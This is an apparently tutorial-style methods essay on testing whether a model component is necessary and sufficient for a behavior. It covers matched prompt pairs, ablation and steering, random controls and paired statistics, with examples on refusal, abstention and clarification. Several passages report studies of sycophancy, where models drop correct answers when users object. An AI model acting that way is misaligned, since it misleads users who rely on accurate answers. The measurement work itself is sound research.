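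*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) sets a useful standard that prompts should give a behavior a chance to appear without naming it. If the behavior is advising users to see a doctor, a message about a sore knee meets this standard, but "Should I see a doctor about my knee?" doesn't, because the model could produce the advice just by echoing the question.

The scoring rule also has to be chosen before the tests are run. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. A model can switch to a wrong answer or withdraw its answer without giving another. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched on 37 questions under plain doubt ("I don't think that's right") but not under an emotional appeal, and on 15 questions under the emotional appeal but not under plain doubt. When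 they also counted withdrawals, the emotional appeal looked more damaging, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Inconsistent scoring may also explain a discrepancy in the results for their largest model. The overall rates for the two objections were 19.5 and 18.8 percent, but the model switched on 33 questions only under plain doubt and on 10 only under the emotional appeal. If both comparisons had counted the same outcome on the same 339 questions, the rates would have differed by 23/339, or about 7 points, instead of 0.7. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the overall rates are misleading, but those rates probably include withdrawals or cover a different set of questions.

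Choosing the rule in advance also prevents researchers from picking the one that gives the neatest result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 18,480 combinations of reasonable choices, including the metric, threshold and type of ablation, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The claims about the circuit often changed with those choices. The paper's analysis plan and two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, were written before the main experiment.

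### Matched pairs within each slice

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, describe a practical way to build pairs. They start with an existing question and have a language model replace the phrase that matters with a blank. Filling the blank with a phrase of the opposite kind gives the other member of the pair. They did this for three reasons a model might not answer:

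| Reason | Model should abstain | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful request | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

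The prompts in the film pair differ by one word. The tutorial pair shares a template, but its topics are as different as health and cooking, so a direction computed from pairs like this could still represent the topic. A tutorial on how to fit a lock to a front door would be a closer match.

In Qwen3-4B, directions from these pairs changed abstention more than directions from separately collected prompts did. That is encouraging, but Itai and colleagues built the test prompts the same way as the pairs, which may have given the directions from the pairs an advantage.

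For the invented assistant, each slice needs its own kind of pair. A symptom pair could vary only how long a knee has hurt. A legal pair could vary whether a landlord's letter threatens eviction or announces a new paint color. For the company's instruction, the researcher can ask the same cooking question with and without the instruction.

The researcher then runs the unedited model on every pair to check that the behavior is more common in one member than in the other. Che and Li ran their swaps only where the confidence interval for this difference excluded zero. Applying that check to a whole slice is better than discarding individual pairs that don't behave as expected, because discarding pairs narrows the population. The pairs used to find the component should also be separate from those used in the final test. Itai and colleagues used 64 pairs per reason to find the component and 128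 for the final test.

### Prompts that can move in either direction

Floor and ceiling effects can limit matched pairs too. Itai and colleagues steered both members of each pair toward and away from abstention. Their model already declined every harmful request, so steering toward abstention could not raise the refusal rate on those requests. It rarely declined the answerable questions, so steering away from abstention could barely lower the rate on them.

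An overall base rate of 50 percent doesn't necessarily solve this. Joad and colleagues reached 50 percent by combining equal numbers of prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had accepted. The average can then rise or fall, but every increase comes from one half of the prompts and every decrease from the other.

Prompts on which the model gives the advice in only some samples work better. The researcher could vary how long the knee has hurt until the assistant recommends a doctor in about 70 percent of samples for one prompt in the pair and 30 percent for the other. The rate can then rise or fall on either prompt. A continuous score, such as the margin between refusing and helpful openings, can also move in both directions and doesn't require repeated sampling.

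Other researchers have changed their prompts for similar reasons. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) added 500 borderline prompts for one analysis because some models refused most of the main dataset. *The Safety Operator* (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Models never refused harmless versions that mentioned protection or prevention, so the final versions used more ambiguous wording. Models refused about 18 to 20 percent of these final versions.

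After choosing prompts by how the model responded, the researcher should measure the base rate again with new samples. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time. A researcher who samples each prompt once and keeps the 50 or so that the model refused has a set with an apparent base rate of 100 percent. If the researcher ran those prompts again without editing the model, it would refuse about half of them, so an ablation that did nothing would seem to remove half of the behavior.

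An intermediate base rate can also reveal unexpected effects. At the weakest strength that Joad and colleagues list for Gemma-2-9B, adding a refusal direction raised refusals of harmful prompts from 50 percent to between 89 and 97 percent, depending on the direction. But refusals of benign prompts fell from 50 percent to between 20 and 29 percent. A test on ordinary harmless prompts, which the model almost never refuses, could not have shown that decrease. Weak steering may sharpen the distinction between harmful and benign requests. However, the 50 percent figure follows from how the researchers selected the prompts, so rerunning the unedited model on the same prompts would be a useful check.

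### Running both members under every condition

The results go into a table with a row for each member of each pair and a column for each condition. Here it contains only the four numbers from the invented study:

| Slice | Prompt | Unedited | v ablated | v added | Random direction ablated | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying symptom | Advice likely | 90% | 9% | | | |
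| Worrying symptom | Advice unlikely | | | | | |
| Legal trouble | Advice likely | | | | | |
| Legal trouble | Advice unlikely | | | | | |
| Company instruction | Advice likely | | | | | |
| Company instruction | Advice unlikely (cooking questions) | 2% | | 51% | | |

The split-prompt design leaves 26 of the 30 cells empty. Each group of empty cells would help exclude a different explanation:

- **The other symptom row.** If adding v to a question about a minor ache makes the assistant recommend a doctor, a difference in topic can't be the reason.
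- **v ablated where the advice is unlikely.** A large change here would suggest that the edit disrupts replies in general.
- **v added where the advice is likely.** This is the earlier check on whether steering gives v its normal "on" value.
- **The random directions.** If they have the same effect as v, the size of the edit may matter more than what v represents.
- **The legal rows.** They test whether v matters for the advice in general or only for health.

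The two edits should use the same layer and tokens. The easiest way to match their strength is to give each prompt the value that v has in its partner prompt, as in installation and removal. Results from any test that ablates v throughout the network need a separate column.

All columns should come from the same software at the same numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that the software they used for ablation made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13 percent of replies, compared with under 1 percent for their usual software. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic changed about one label in ten. Either difference could be mistaken for an effect of the edit if it affected only one column.

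Most studies match random directions to the real direction by length, but two edits of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matched them by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. It tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. That direction moved the paper's score by 4.23, while one random direction in 20 moved it by at least 2.35. The real direction had a clearly larger effect, but general disruption alone could produce more than half of it.

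Luo and colleagues also built control directions by reversing a random selection of the pairs before averaging. About a quarter of these had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, so some were too similar to it to serve as good controls. Researchers who use this method should report those similarities. The problem didn't arise in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), where controls matched by length, shuffled labels or disruption all had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real directions.

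### Testing both sides of a pair: ungrammatical sentences

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, provide a good template for the ablation half of the table. They asked whether language models contain latents that detect grammatical errors. They used BLiMP, a benchmark covering 13 grammatical phenomena, which pairs a well-formed sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs by a single word, such as "The nurses are late" and "The nurses is late".

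For each phenomenon, they found the latents that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, then ablated them on both members of each pair. If these latents detect errors and make the model treat a sentence as less likely, ablation should make the ungrammatical sentence more likely and leave the well-formed one alone. They set three criteria:

1. Ablation raises the likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences by more than ablating random latents does.
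2. The likelihood of the well-formed sentences changes by less than 0.05 on a log scale, and not significantly more or less than with random latents.
3. Ablation favors the ungrammatical sentences over the well-formed ones, again by more than the random control.

The first criterion by itself would have produced an impressive result. In two of the six models, all 13 phenomena passed it. When a phenomenon had to pass all three at the same layer, only one of 13 did so in GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. Two results from GPT-2 show why the well-formed sentences matter:

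| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical: candidate latents | Ungrammatical: random latents | Well-formed: candidate latents | Well-formed: random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.263 | −0.021 | +0.229 | −0.022 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | +0.185 | +0.025 | +0.046 | +0.018 |

For subject–verb agreement, ablation raised the likelihood of both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence by nearly the same amount. The latents seem to affect the likelihood the model assigns to almost any sentence of this kind. A researcher who tested only ungrammatical sentences would have concluded that the latents detect errors.

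Even the single success is uncertain. Hardy and Padó also break down the GPT-2 results by phenomenon, using the layer where each phenomenon met the most criteria. A phenomenon that passed all three criteria should therefore appear in the breakdown as passing all three, but none of those listed passed the second.

On the other hand, two of the criteria may be too strict. Determiner–noun agreement stayed within the 0.05 limit on well-formed sentences but failed because its small effect differed significantly from the random control. With enough sentences, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Requiring the whole confidence interval to fall within the limit would be better. The formula for the third criterion compares the two sentences' likelihoods after ablation, not how much each one changed. A phenomenon can therefore pass only if the edited model assigns higher likelihood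 to the ungrammatical sentences on average. Determiner–noun agreement failed this criterion too, although ablation raised the likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences four times as much as that of the well-formed ones.

The study didn't include steering. To add a steering test, a researcher could run the model on the grammatical sentence with the latents set to their values from its ungrammatical partner. This should make the grammatical sentence less likely.

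### Counting which items changed

Running every condition on the same prompts also improves the statistics. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that differences measured on the same inputs often vary much less than separate estimates do. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gives an example in which the behavior was asking for clarification instead of answering. Llama 3.3 70B did this on 42 of 100 requests involving mild conflicts of values.

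Jalal-Kamali computed a difference-of-means direction from half of the requests and tested it on the other half, then exchanged the halves and repeated the ablation test. The steering test used the same 50 requests as the first ablation test. The table gives the number of requests on which the model asked for clarification, and how many changed in each direction:

| Edit | Requests | Before | After | Stopped asking | Started asking | Exact p-value |
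|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction ablated | First 50 | 21 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Random direction ablated | First 50 | 21 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Direction ablated | Other 50 | 23 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 0.000008 |
| Random direction ablated | Other 50 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction added | First 50 | 20 | 43 | 0 | 23 | 0.0000002 |
| Direction subtracted | First 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.000002 |

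The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If an edit had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. In the second ablation test, all 18 changes went the same way, which would then have a probability of 2 × 0.5¹⁸, or about 0.000008, counting both possible directions.

The totals before and after an edit aren't enough to calculate the p-value. If the fall from 21 to 9 had consisted of 12 changes in one direction, the p-value would have been about 0.0005. With 14 changes one way and 2 the other, it is 0.004. If the same fall had come from 20 changes one way and 8 the other, it would be about 0.04. Jalal-Kamali describes the changes as one-directional, but that is strictly true only of the second ablation test. A paper should report the number of changes in each direction so that readers can check.

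Counting the changes in each direction is also useful when the total hardly changes. When Che and Li set the unknown-entity latent to a high natural value, abstention rose by only six questions out of 400, but 30 replies changed, 18 toward abstaining and 12 toward answering. The edit changed the model's behavior on some questions without pushing it consistently in one direction.

A confidence interval shows how large the effect might be. The usual approximation for paired data gives a fall of 24 percentage points for the first ablation test (95 percent interval about 10 to 38) and 36 points for the second (about 23 to 49). If a dataset contains several versions of the same question, the researcher should resample whole questions to compute the interval, as Aamir and Bin Adil did, because the versions aren't independent.

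Small slices limit what the test can detect. Five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so a slice with fewer than six changes can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Running two tests in each of three slices makes six tests. A standard correction for six tests would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and a slice would need at least eight changes to reach it. A researcher who picks the best of many components also has to correct for that search or test the chosen component on new pairs.

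Researchers can also require that adding and subtracting a direction have opposite effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) counts a direction as having bidirectional support only if adding it raises the score, subtracting it lowers the score, and both results are significant after correction. Jalal-Kamali's direction would pass easily. But subtraction isn't the same as ablation. Subtracting that direction eliminated every request for clarification, while ablating it at all 80 layers left nine.

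### Wording the claim

Once the table is complete, the pattern of results largely determines the wording:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Installation produces the behavior and removal stops it in every slice | Necessary and sufficient for the behavior in this population, with the size of both effects |
| Both tests succeed in only one slice | The same claim, limited to that slice |
| Only installation works | The component can produce the behavior, but removing it at this site doesn't stop it |
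| Only removal works | The behavior depends on the component, but the component isn't enough to produce it on these prompts |
| Steering works only beyond the natural range | Strong edits to the component can control the behavior |
| Ablation changes both members of each pair equally | The component affects the output in general |
| Random directions work as well | No claim about this component |
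| The two tests used unmatched prompts | Two separate claims, each naming its prompts |

A defensible summary for the invented assistant would be: "Ablating v removed most advice to consult a professional on health questions. Adding v produced such advice on about half of cooking questions." This is slightly longer than "v is necessary and sufficient for the advice", but readers won't mistake it for a claim about legal questions.

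Jalal-Kamali's result supports a stronger statement because both tests used some of the same requests: "On these requests, ablating the direction at every layer removed more than half of the model's requests for clarification, and adding it at layer 40 more than doubled them." The layers are included because the two edits were not equivalent. What the direction represents is left out because it could partly be how ambiguous a request is. The requests were not matched pairs, and a much smaller model's activations also predicted fairly well which ones the larger model would ask about.

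### Auditing a finished paper

A reader can draw the same table for a published study, with a row for each set of prompts, and fill in whatever the paper reports. The empty cells show what its conclusion assumes. This would also be a simple way to apply Lin and Liu's proposal that papers disclose their assumptions. Six questions cover most of what the table can't show:

1. Does the population in the title or abstract match the prompts in the rows?
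2. Did the researchers choose the component by running either test, and if so, on which prompts?
3. Did they measure the base rates again after selecting the prompts?
4. Do the two edits use the same layers and tokens, and values within the natural range?
5. Does one scoring rule apply to every cell?
6. How many items changed in each direction, and how many changed under a random edit?

Jalal-Kamali's study does well on the first and fifth questions and reports most of the counts for the sixth. Its main weakness is on the fourth. Steering changed one layer, while ablation changed all 80. The strongest steering added a vector about as long as a typical activation, and the paper doesn't compare this with the values that naturally occur along that direction. It also doesn't report a steering control with a random direction. An edit that large might change many replies whatever its direction,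 but adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, so simple disruption is an unlikely explanation.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) uses different prompts for ablation and steering. It examines two groups of 250 latents in Gemma-2-9B, one for refusals of harmful content and one for questions about the model itself. The ablation tests use 10 to 20 prompts per condition from categories that the model refuses, while the steering tests use 50 ordinary prompts. Setting the latents to their average values on refused prompts made the model refuse 8 of the 50 ordinary prompts with one group and 7 with the other. Random latents produced no refusals in 150 trials.

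The steering strength and the random control are both good. The study also ablated each group on the other category's prompts, a test that many papers leave out. But the steering results appear under the heading "sufficiency", which is a strong word for an edit that failed on at least 84 percent of prompts. The style of the refusals is more persuasive. When steered with the harm latents, the model called learning Spanish "potentially dangerous", and with the other group it replied that it was a language model and couldn't learn. The evidence fits well with the claim that each group can trigger its own style of refusal on about one ordinary prompt in seven.

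### When the full design isn't possible or worth the cost

Some behaviors have no natural matched pair. For example, it is hard to find a minimal change to a request that would make a model sycophantic without also changing what the user says. Aamir and Bin Adil partly solved this by comparing replies to the same question after different objections, using only questions on which the model gave in to some objections but not others. This removes differences between questions but not between objections. They found apparent signals for giving in in the attention heads of the first layer, which is too early in the computation to have determined the reply, so some of the signal probably came from the wording of the objections.

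A researcher can avoid differences in wording by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, since the model may give in on one sample and resist on the next. But the activations at the end of the prompt are identical in both cases, so copying them from one to the other changes nothing. The researcher can still ablate and steer on these prompts and compare how often the model gives in. This tests both edits on the same set of prompts, but it provides no natural activation value for "on" or "off".

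A more serious objection is that constructed pairs may not resemble what users write. Aamir and Bin Adil wrote five versions of each objection, some without an explicit request to reconsider. Without that request, the model often responded to the framing instead of the question. For example, it might reply that it had no friends when told that the user's friends disagreed. The model withdrew its answer in 0.9 percent of replies to the original wording, compared with 25 to 30 percent for three of the new versions. Small changes that seem irrelevant to a researcher can therefore change the behavior.

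Borderline prompts have a similar problem, because a component might determine the behavior in close cases but have little influence in obvious ones. The best remedy is to add a random sample of real prompts from each slice and run the same conditions on it. If the results agree with those from the pairs, the way the pairs were constructed probably did little harm. If they disagree, the results from the pairs still support a claim about the pairs, but not about the population of real prompts.

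The full design also needs more replies. The invented study needed 400, while five conditions on 100 pairs in each of three slices need 3,000, or 30,000 with ten samples per prompt. Generating them is cheap for a small model and short replies, but not always. Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the ablation of their largest model because of a spending limit they had set in advance. A researcher with a small budget should probably keep both members of each pair, use fewer slices, and limit the claim to the slices tested. Dropping the random controls or the second member of each pair would save as much, but would leave even that narrower claim in doubt.

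Finally, some researchers want only to control a model, not to explain it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind an assistant's personas, prefers steering in both directions to ablation because several latents can carry the same information, so ablating one may have no visible effect. This is sensible for learning what a latent can do. Someone who wants to make a deployed model refuse more often also doesn't need to know whether the model normally uses the direction or whether the steering strength is natural. But they need results for each slice of the dataset and for prompts the model should not refuse, because an edit that works on average may fail on the requests that matter most. They can skip the necessity test if they don't call the component necessary.
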